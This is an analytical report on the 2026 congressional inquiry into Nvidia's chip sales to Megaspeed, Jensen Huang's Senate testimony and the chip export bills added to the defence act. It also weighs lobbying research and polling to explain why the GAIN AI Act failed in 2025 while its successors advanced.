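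Stepansky (2026) reported in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* that Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days after he resigned. By then Congress had begun looking into Nvidia's exports. On 12 November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said a consensus was growing in favour of limits on chip sales to China. Republicans were trying to add restrictions to the defence bill, and lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills. ABC News reported that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak, which gave the company a strong reason to settle its quarrel with Congress.

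House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Afterwards, they accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks (AP, 2026). They also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and said that his testimony differed from Huang's. On 3 December, Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on export controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*.

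### What lawmakers allege about Megaspeed

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, described Megaspeed at the hearing as an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. His questions appear in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. He said Megaspeed grew very quickly from 2023, when Alice Huang took control and the Biden administration tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-owned companies. Citing Bloomberg, he said it went on to import at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

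The main allegation is that some of these chips ended up in China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. She also said the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly "muzzled" its own investigators. Van Hollen added that, according to news reports, Blackwell chips had reached China, although the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell them there.

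Van Hollen also suggested that the relationship explained why Megaspeed got so many chips. The Information, a technology publication, had reported that Alice Huang told colleagues and customers she could always obtain supplies because of her connections at Nvidia. Jensen Huang called this boasting and said that his business team had managed the account throughout. He said the relationship began in late 2024, which was about a year after Megaspeed started growing rapidly. If that is right, the relationship cannot explain how Megaspeed became a large customer, though it could have affected how Nvidia treated the company later.

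What Huang knew about the customer matters more for export policy. He testified that Alice Huang had called him while the authorities in Singapore were holding her for questioning, so at some point he learned that a foreign government was looking into her. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Nick Patience, a technology analyst who watched the whole hearing, noted that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he had found out about this.

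In October Huang said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. He later told Van Hollen that staff had visited the sites, compared the chips in the data centres with Nvidia's shipping records, and found no evidence to support the claims.

The check had a large gap because it did not cover all of Megaspeed's affiliates. "We don't know all of them today," Huang said, explaining that Nvidia was learning about them from the press. If Nvidia had shipped 10,000 chips to Megaspeed and found them all in Megaspeed's data centre, for example, the check would still have missed 5,000 more that an affiliate had bought from a server maker. Huang said that Nvidia could not yet draw any conclusion about Blackwell chips in China.

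The Chip Security Act would partly address this problem because it tracks chips rather than customers, so it would cover chips held by affiliates. But according to Newsroom America, one method it permits is a company attestation. An attestation is only as reliable as the company's knowledge, which was poor in Megaspeed's case.

Officials have not accused Nvidia of breaking the law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he replied, "Not that I recall." He also said that, as far as he knew, no law enforcement body had asked him to keep or hand over records. His answers make the department's statement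 less reassuring. Investigators could be examining Megaspeed without having approached him, but they may also have found no evidence against Nvidia because they had hardly looked.

### What Huang said about smuggling

In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the hearing Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling them. Huang answered that, "regretfully", he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside.

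Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell these to data centres and cloud companies. He said that there were "sources of leakages" further down this supply chain. He still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News.

The two statements are consistent if smugglers always buy at second or third hand. But Nvidia sells directly to server makers, and prosecutors had already indicted a co-founder of one, Super Micro Computer. Even without a conviction, the indictment makes "great confidence" hard to justify.

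In his carefully worded prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never supplied restricted products to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. This could be true even if several customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia did not believe they were. The House members' charge of wilful blindness targets this defence. American export rules count deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask.

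Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to users with links to China's military. Huang said it was hard to know who these users were, "because obviously they're not my customers". He is right that a chip designer cannot see everyone who rents computing time from a cloud company that bought its servers from another firm. This is the best argument for giving cloud companies some of the duty to know who their users are, which the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS do.

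In 2025 Huang had said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. He now told the committee that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia would share information with the government. He described several changes inside the company:

- a chief compliance officer, who Patience says will report to both Huang and the board,
- a vice president of global intelligence,
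- a board committee to oversee national security and export controls, and
- a chief security officer who reports directly to Huang.

These changes may help, but most of them add people inside Nvidia, and by Huang's account the smuggling happens outside it. The exception is Fleet Intelligence, the tracking software that Nvidia had made compulsory for some foreign cloud companies three days earlier. Huang warned that not every customer or country would accept it. Under a voluntary or company-run scheme, a reluctant customer can look for a seller that doesn't require tracking. Under the Chip Security Act, every American seller would have to require it, and the customer's alternatives would be foreign chips such as Huawei's.

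### American buyers and older chips

Huang testified exactly a year after the GAIN AI Act was left out of the defence bill, and his statement included the act's main idea. One of the three principles he set out was that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" and should have more of them than any other country. In December 2025 he had called the act more harmful to the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule.

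Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed if American companies were clamouring for the same ones. Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. He did not repeat in this exchange Nvidia's 2025 statement that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. He explained why Nvidia has foreign customers, but did not say which customers come first when there are too few chips.

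The GAIN AI Act might not have changed the outcome, because its final text would have put American buyers ahead of a Singapore company like Megaspeed only if that company still had a Chinese parent or headquarters.

Huang's principle is also narrower than the act, because he spoke of the "most advanced" chips, while the act covered older and weaker ones, including the H20. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he supported any sales to China, he said older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". Nvidia has made the same argument since 2025, and it is the part of the company's position that has changed least.

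### The charge of lobbying

Warren accused Huang of blocking the previous year's restrictions. "Mr. Huang lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won," she said, according to Decoding Fox News. She argued that this gave Nvidia another year without new limits on its sales.

Huang declined to testify at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on AI in June 2026, then had a private dinner with Republican senators. In a statement on the committee's website, Warren asked whether he had been lobbying senators to kill bills on chip exports. She had already criticised him for opposing the GAIN AI Act when he met Senate Republicans in December 2025.

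Huang did not mention lobbying in his written statement. When asked about payments, he said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, but denied paying $1 million to attend a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, saying he had been a guest. Van Hollen said Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and Huang did not dispute this in his reply. A gift of that size would be about five times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025. Companies do not count such gifts in the lobbying totals they report.

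The gifts make Nvidia's lobbying reports an even less complete guide to how the company sought influence. But the gifts do not show what the giver received in return, and Huang could already make his case to the president directly.

### What Nvidia now supports

Nvidia had changed its public position on several points by December, though some of the changes are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position by 3 December 2026 |
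|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | No evidence of it (May 2025) | Smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia's chips |
| Location tracking | Customers may choose it (December 2025) | Neoclouds outside the United States must use it |
| American buyers first | The GAIN AI Act would harm the United States (December 2025) | Americans should get the most advanced chips first |
| Limits set by Congress | One government body to enforce the law is "plenty" (January 2026) | Nvidia would support efforts by Congress to set limits on chip transfers |
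| Older chips for China | Nvidia should be free to sell them | Nvidia should be free to sell them if the government permits it |

Nvidia has acted only on tracking. In its announcement of 30 November, the day before the House interview, it promised to support Congress and to apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres anywhere in the world that supply computing power to China and other restricted countries. This appears to be the rule on remote access that BIS had issued earlier that month. If so, Nvidia was partly promising to do what the law already required.

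A company that supports "efforts" to set limits, rather than a specific bill, can still ask for a higher threshold, a shorter ban or an exemption. At the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were reportedly seeking the administration's help to remove or weaken parts of the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, so Nvidia's new position was at most two months old.

Huang's written statement named none of the pending bills. The closest he came to a position on them was to say that the US government "sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully", whatever the outcome. Nvidia would have to obey any new law anyway, so the statement did not amount to an endorsement of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act or the MATCH Act.

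Still, Nvidia now has less to lose from these bills than it did a year earlier. It has built a tracking tool and made some customers use it, so a law requiring AMD and others to do something similar could protect Nvidia from losing sales to them. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make Huawei's chips. Nvidia forecast no sales of data-centre computing chips to China for the coming quarter, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would take away little income that it expected.

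### Scott's approval

As chairman of the Senate committee that handles export controls, Scott could have kept the three bills out of the defence package by withholding his consent. On the morning of the hearing, Politico reported, in a passage that Political Wire quotes, that he had publicly supported them "for the first time".

Scott repeated this to Huang in person, saying that several members of his committee had export-control legislation that should be part of the defence act. He named three Republicans, Jim Banks, Pete Ricketts and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and told Huang he hoped for his "full throated" support for some of the legislation.

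Scott signed off the same day on adding the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, and his was the last approval the negotiators needed. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate and then failed at this stage. This time, the leaders agreed to include the three bills before the Senate had held a floor vote on them.

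The hearing probably made it harder for Scott to refuse. He opened it by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), so blocking the bills later that day would have been difficult to explain. He also faced pressure within his committee, where Banks sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, Ricketts led the MATCH Act, and Warren and Kim had each co-sponsored one of the two.

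Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed in July, four months before Huang resigned, to put the same three bills in his amendment to the defence bill, so the scandal did not create the package.

### What the negotiated ban would do

The best-known term in the package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that the ban would apply to Nvidia and other AI chipmakers. The H200, a generation older, would remain available under case-by-case licences, so the ban would leave Trump's December 2025 decision in place.

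Banks's Senate bill in April put no end date on the ban, though Commerce could eventually have changed the technical limits. The 18-month period first appeared in July, when WBIW published Banks's summary of the version Wicker had accepted. So the biggest concession on the ban came well before the final talks, and the inquiry into Nvidia did not lead negotiators to reverse it.

If Trump signed the defence act in late December, the 18 months would end around June 2028. By then Blackwell would no longer be near the top of Nvidia's range, because the company already has a newer generation of chips, Rubin. Commerce could still refuse to license Blackwell chips for China after that date, but the law might no longer require it to. That outcome would be quite close to the policy Huang defended to Britt, under which Americans get the newest chips and China may buy older ones later.

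Supporters could reply that 18 months is a long time in AI, and that Chinese developers would have to use weaker chips throughout. They could also try to extend the ban, but that would require another law, whereas the ban would expire without any action by opponents.

The package may also do little about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In his opening statement, Scott complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. But the three bills he approved did not include the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with this most directly and which the House had passed easily. The July version of Banks's bill covered part of the problem by requiring Commerce to certify that an export would not help unauthorised parties gain remote access. BIS's November rule covers more of it, but BIS can withdraw it without asking Congress.

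### The White House's position

Trump personally supported Huang throughout. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the committee that the president had called him twice while he was away from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials give the board assurances about his return. Warren went further, saying that Trump had "personally intervened with the Nvidia board".

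Warren said that some officials had a financial interest too, since Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently held some as well. If so, they stood to gain from Huang's return and from a milder bill, but this does not show that either prospect influenced them.

The administration said less about the bills. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". He promised further action to protect American technology but did not publicly back the three measures. Another spokesman had given a similar answer in September.

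This is a clear change from 2025, when White House officials called Republican leaders to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. One possible reason is that the negotiated ban restricts Trump much less. He had already refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, and he could still offer H200s. He would lose the option to offer Blackwell chips in talks with Xi Jinping, but his Cabinet had already resisted that idea. The inquiry also made open opposition riskier, since officials would have had to argue against export limits while Congress was asking why they had not enforced the existing ones.

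Lutnick has yet to answer that question in public. After Huang finished testifying, the committee voted by voice to authorise a subpoena for use if Lutnick does not appear on 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed it because Lutnick had indicated he would not come. Tillis said this had led to "two more holds" on nominees for Commerce posts. Lutnick wrote on X that he would be there. His testimony may come too late to affect the chip bills, because negotiators hoped to release the defence package before then.

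### Where the defence bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the three chip bills were not law. They were part of the defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. According to Cooper and Burke, the full House had approved its version of the defence act by mid-October, when the Senate's had only reached the committee stage. Negotiators were now preparing a single text, and Bloomberg reported that they might release it within days.

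That text will determine whether Congress can vote on individual sales, which the House drafts of the AI OVERWATCH Act allowed and the Senate bill did not. It will also determine how precisely a company must know where its chips are, since the drafts of the Chip Security Act differ on this. Until the text is out, leaders could still remove a provision, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

Both chambers must then pass the package and Trump must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats take control of the next Congress and have promised vigorous oversight, as Patience notes. Nvidia and the White House might therefore face a stricter law if they delay this package.

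## How much of the outcome lobbying explains

Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, and in December 2025 negotiators left the act out of the defence bill. Senator Warren told Jensen Huang that he had lobbied to kill the restrictions "and he won". But four other factors could have produced the same result, and at least one of them probably mattered more than the lobbying.

The five explanations overlap, since a company can lobby a president and a president can use the defence act's procedure. But they lead to different predictions.

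| Main cause | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | The side with more money or better access wins, and officials change position after companies approach them |
| The president's own preference | Bills fail when the White House opposes them and advance when it does not, whoever spends more |
| The procedure of the defence act | Bills with large majorities fail at stages where a few people can refuse |
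| Real disagreement about the policy | Many opponents have no chips to sell, and better drafting wins some of them over |
| Low public attention | Members drop a bill when few voters are watching and keep it when many are |

### Money and results in 98 disputes

Famous lobbying fights are a poor guide to how lobbying usually works, because people remember the dramatic ones. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by choosing issues at random. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002, they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped those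 who wanted the same result on an issue into "sides", 214 in all, and followed each issue for about four years.

Policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time.

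One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together, so they win or lose together. Another is that a powerful group tends to attract powerful opponents. Both happened with the GAIN AI Act, when Microsoft and Amazon joined small advocacy groups against Nvidia. Baumgartner and colleagues found a large imbalance of resources on only 19 issues. The richer side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it was defending existing policy, and on five of the twelve where it wanted change.

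The researchers also estimated how much each factor mattered with the others held constant. In the table below, a "low" resource advantage is at the 20th percentile and a "high" one at the 80th.

| Result after two years | Comparison | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep existing policy | Low or high resource advantage | 76% or 94% |
| Challengers win a change | Low or high resource advantage | 17% or 32% |
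| Challengers win a change | Administration not defending existing policy, or defending it | 24% or 6% |
| Defenders keep existing policy | Administration not seeking change, or seeking it | 88% or 29% |

The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act were challengers. Their corporate allies were richer, which should have helped them a little, but the administration opposed them, and in this study such opposition cut the chance of success by three-quarters. On these numbers, White House opposition explains the act's removal better than Nvidia's lobbying budget does.

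The estimate for the administration is weaker than it looks, because the administration defended existing policy on only 18 of the issues and presidents may avoid fights they expect to lose. A simpler comparison in the same study shows no such effect. The side with more "high-level" government allies, a group that included the White House and party leaders in Congress, won only 45% of 31 issues. The president's influence appears only when the researchers separate the administration from other allies and account for which side wanted change.

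Lobbying can still do harm even though money is only weakly linked to results. Baumgartner and colleagues pointed out that existing policy may already favour the groups that lobbied for it years earlier. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cited research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect which policies the government adopts. Total spending on the two sides can cancel out while a few of the most powerful groups still tend to get what they want. Nvidia spent less than Amazon or Microsoft, but its chief executive meets the president, which puts the company close to the top in access.

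### Why blocking is easier than passing

Suppose a provision needs the consent of five people, such as committee chairs and party leaders, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is:

**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%**

An opponent can block the provision by persuading any one of the five to refuse, and can choose whoever is easiest to persuade. A supporter who makes one person certain to agree raises the provision's chance only to 41%, and has to win over all five to be sure of success.

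In practice, leaders do not decide independently of one another. A call from the White House can turn several House Republicans against a bill at once, so a president's opposition hurts a bill more than the reluctance of one committee chair. Support can spread in the same way, which may have helped the three chip bills in December 2026.

Opponents of a bill may not need to spend much to influence it. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examined bills to suspend tariffs on imported parts and materials, using lobbying data from 1999 to 2006. A suspension saves importers money but can hurt American companies that make the same goods. The more of these competitors objected, the less likely Congress was to grant the suspension, even after accounting for what companies spent on lobbying. Tariff suspensions are far more obscure than AI chips, so the effect may be smaller for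 chip export bills. But the result suggests that a letter from the SIA could influence a bill even though it costs almost nothing to write.

Blocking a bill rarely settles the issue for long. Lobbying continued for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. After his chip bill failed in December 2025, Senator Banks introduced another within five months.

### Did Nvidia change anyone's mind?

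Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If their job were to buy votes or change minds, they should concentrate on the undecided. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying mostly helps allies do more. Members of Congress care about more issues than their staff have time to work on. If an office can spare 20 hours for a chip bill and a lobbyist brings research and draft amendments that would have taken the staff 30, the office can do 50 hours' worth of work. The member becomes more active without changing his or her opinion.

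They also found the evidence for vote buying weak. In one careful study they cite, farm groups influenced votes by giving legislators only about $180 more during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and about $130 more in 1990. They remarked that legislators were practically giving their votes away at those prices. They also noted that policy groups with no money to offer get plenty of access. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which sent fact sheets to Republicans on the House committee, fits this description.

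The theory also fits Nvidia's alliance with David Sacks, though Hall and Deardorff were writing about legislators. Sacks already wanted to sell American chips widely, so Nvidia did not have to persuade him and could instead supply facts and arguments for a campaign he was willing to run anyway. Nvidia does not seem to have changed the minds of the GAIN AI Act's main supporters either. Cotton and Warren, who backed the act in 2025, both co-sponsored Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act the next year. A company can therefore defeat a bill without changing anyone's mind if the people who agree with it can block it.

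The best evidence that Nvidia persuaded the administration predates the GAIN AI Act. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, after Huang had asked Trump to ease the limits. Axios reported in November 2025 that Huang had convinced key officials that it was good for an American company to serve the Chinese market. The administration also had other reasons, including a trade deal. But if Huang did help form the president's view, lobbying and the president's preference overlap as explanations of the outcome, and Nvidia's most effective lobbying against the act may have taken place before Banks wrote it.

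Lobbying can also affect what a bill contains. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, by Ellis and Groll, extends Hall and Deardorff's idea to a model in which both the policymaker and the lobby can gather information with limited resources. Policymakers in the model can also act strategically to draw this help from lobbyists. Such influence is a real risk for the Chip Security Act, because Nvidia knows far more than Congress about what its chips can do. Within ten weeks in 2025, House drafters moved towards the industry on nearly every disputed point. That is a clearer sign of industry influence than the removal of the GAIN AI Act, although some of the changes, such as allowing audits for chips with no outside connection, fixed faults in the bill.

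### The president, the procedure and the arguments

White House opposition explains the events of 2025 well, except that the Senate kept the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill despite Sacks's efforts. The administration prevailed only in the private talks that followed. In 2026 Nvidia and AMD reportedly asked the administration for help again, but there were no reports that officials had made similar calls before leaders agreed to include the three bills. Lobbying seems to have had much less effect without active White House support.

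The bills advanced in 2026 partly because they required the president to give up less, since the ban on Blackwell chips matched his existing policy.

Congress used the same procedure for the defence act in both years, so the procedure cannot explain why the results differed. It does explain how a provision with so much support could disappear without a vote, and why the White House made its calls when it did, in November 2025. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump will have to sign "almost anything" in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. If West is right, the president has most of his influence before negotiators publish the text.

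People disagreed about the bills on their merits, including at think tanks outside the chip industry, and some objections to the early drafts were sound. If these objections had been the main obstacle, Banks's rewrite should have saved the act. According to Axios, Amazon and Microsoft liked the changes, but the White House kept opposing the act. Few members of Congress openly opposed the chip bills in either year.

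Some opponents held their position even after the scandal. Five days after Huang resigned, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, published a column urging Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt 2026). Others still shared his view, but by then too few of them were in a position to block the package.

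Low public attention made it easy to drop the GAIN AI Act, since nobody had to explain the decision to voters. The scandal made dropping the chip bills harder for Tim Scott, who endorsed them on the morning he was due to question Huang in public. However, public attention does not reliably get laws passed. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how prominent an issue was and whether policy changed, with a correlation of 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four (a perfect correlation would be 1). More attention can bring in opponents as well as supporters.

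### Comparing the two years

The two years look like a natural experiment. The same president was in office, many of the same senators sponsored the bills, and Nvidia lobbied in both years. The GAIN AI Act failed, while its successors reached the final package. It would be easy to credit the scandal, but too much else had changed:

- Trump had approved H200 sales, which gave his critics something specific to oppose, although few of the chips reached China.
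- Democrats had won control of the next Congress, so Republicans who wanted a milder law had a reason to settle.
- Nvidia had made some customers use its tracking software and had softened its public position.
- The bills themselves were different, and the ban on Blackwell chips had an end date.

With two cases and at least five changes, nobody can calculate how much each change contributed. But the scandal and the elections cannot explain how the three bills got into the Senate's package, because Wicker had agreed to include them in July, before either. Getting into the package was also no advance on 2025, when the GAIN AI Act got at least as far.

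The two years differ at the next stage, when leaders from both chambers settle the final text. By then, the scandal had broken, the election had been decided and Nvidia had changed its position, all within about a month. The scandal probably made it harder to refuse the bills, and the election probably made it riskier for Nvidia's allies to delay them, but the bills might have survived with only one of these events.

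The 2026 result was not final either. On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, and he expected "policy concessions" along the way. Scott approved all three bills later that day, which must have improved the odds, but a late change to the text could still give the companies much of what they wanted.

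### What members of Congress had agreed to

People on both sides spoke of a "consensus" on chip exports, but they used the word for several kinds of support, some of which required very little of members of Congress.

| Stage | What support costs a member | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Little, since most bills never reach a vote | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act |
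| Committee vote | A public position on the text | 42–2 for the House version |
| Floor vote on one bill | A position that every voter can check | 369–22 in the House for the Remote Access Security Act |
| Floor vote on the defence act | Little, since voting no means opposing the whole act | 77–20 in the Senate, with the GAIN AI Act included |
| Private consent to the final text | Possible conflict with the White House or party leaders | Refused to the GAIN AI Act in 2025, given to three bills in 2026 |
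| Overriding a veto | For Republicans, open conflict with their own president | No vote on any chip bill |

The Senate passed the defence bill with 77 votes, more than the 67 needed to override a veto, but this is weak evidence of support for the GAIN AI Act. Whatever senators thought of the act, they could have voted for the bill to fund the military or against it for some unrelated reason.

The House vote on the Remote Access Security Act is better evidence, because members were voting on a single bill. But the bill banned nothing, and Trump had not threatened to veto it. If he had, and 109 of the 369 supporters had changed sides, the House would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Those 109 votes equal about half of the House's Republicans. A loss on that scale is easy to imagine, because the committee that backed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 had split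 along party lines over whether to call H200 sales a danger to national security.

Senators commit themselves to even less by agreeing at a hearing. Two days after Huang testified, Banks called the hearing "the most bipartisan hearing I've ever been a part of", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Senators of both parties were angry with Nvidia, but they did not have to vote there on whether China should get the H200, the question that had divided the parties in January.

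### What the public wants

Polls show majorities in favour of limits. The Reagan Institute questioned Americans in the days after the November elections for its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), published on 3 December. IANS reported that 64% wanted American chip trade policy to prioritise preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. It also reported that 57% favoured strict government limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

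Banks cited the survey as showing that "over 60 per cent" of Americans did not want to send China the best chips. That figure matches the result for the question about priorities. When asked about limiting sales, 57% supported limits and more than a third opposed them, a much larger share than voted against any of the chip bills in Congress.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, surveyed 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June about the bills themselves (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). The margin of error was 3.9 points.

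| Bill | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support | Independents in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 66% | 13% | 72% | 63% | 61% |
| MATCH Act | 63% | 14% | 77% | 59% | 50% |
| Chip Security Act | 60% | 15% | 68% | 57% | 54% |

Republican voters supported all three bills most strongly, even though a Republican White House had fought the GAIN AI Act. These numbers probably overstate how firm the support is, because most respondents would have been hearing about the bills for the first time. The questionnaire from the AI Policy Institute (2026) described the MATCH Act as making companies in allied countries follow the same rules as American ones "to prevent selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China". It did not mention that allies objected or that American companies might lose sales. Even after this favourable description, 23% of respondents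 and 30% of independents were unsure.

Americans' views on trade with China are more mixed than their answers to the chip questions suggest. American Compass (2026), which favours tighter controls, surveyed 1,000 Americans with the polling company YouGov in May. Most saw China as a rival or an adversary, but 59% thought the opening of markets between the two countries over the past 25 years had been mostly good. The figure was 82% among the youngest adults.

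Public opinion does not seem to have caused the change between 2025 and 2026. In June, 64% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that the government should restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, and 25% wanted to maximise exports. The Reagan Institute got almost the same split, 64% to 24%, on a similar question five months later. The two polls show no sign of a large shift, although their wording and samples differed and some people may have answered the second before they had heard about Huang's resignation.

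Even if a majority supports a chip bill, voters may not punish a member of Congress who lets it fail. When the Reagan Institute described the midterm campaigns, it named the war in Iran and relations with Israel as the prominent subjects.
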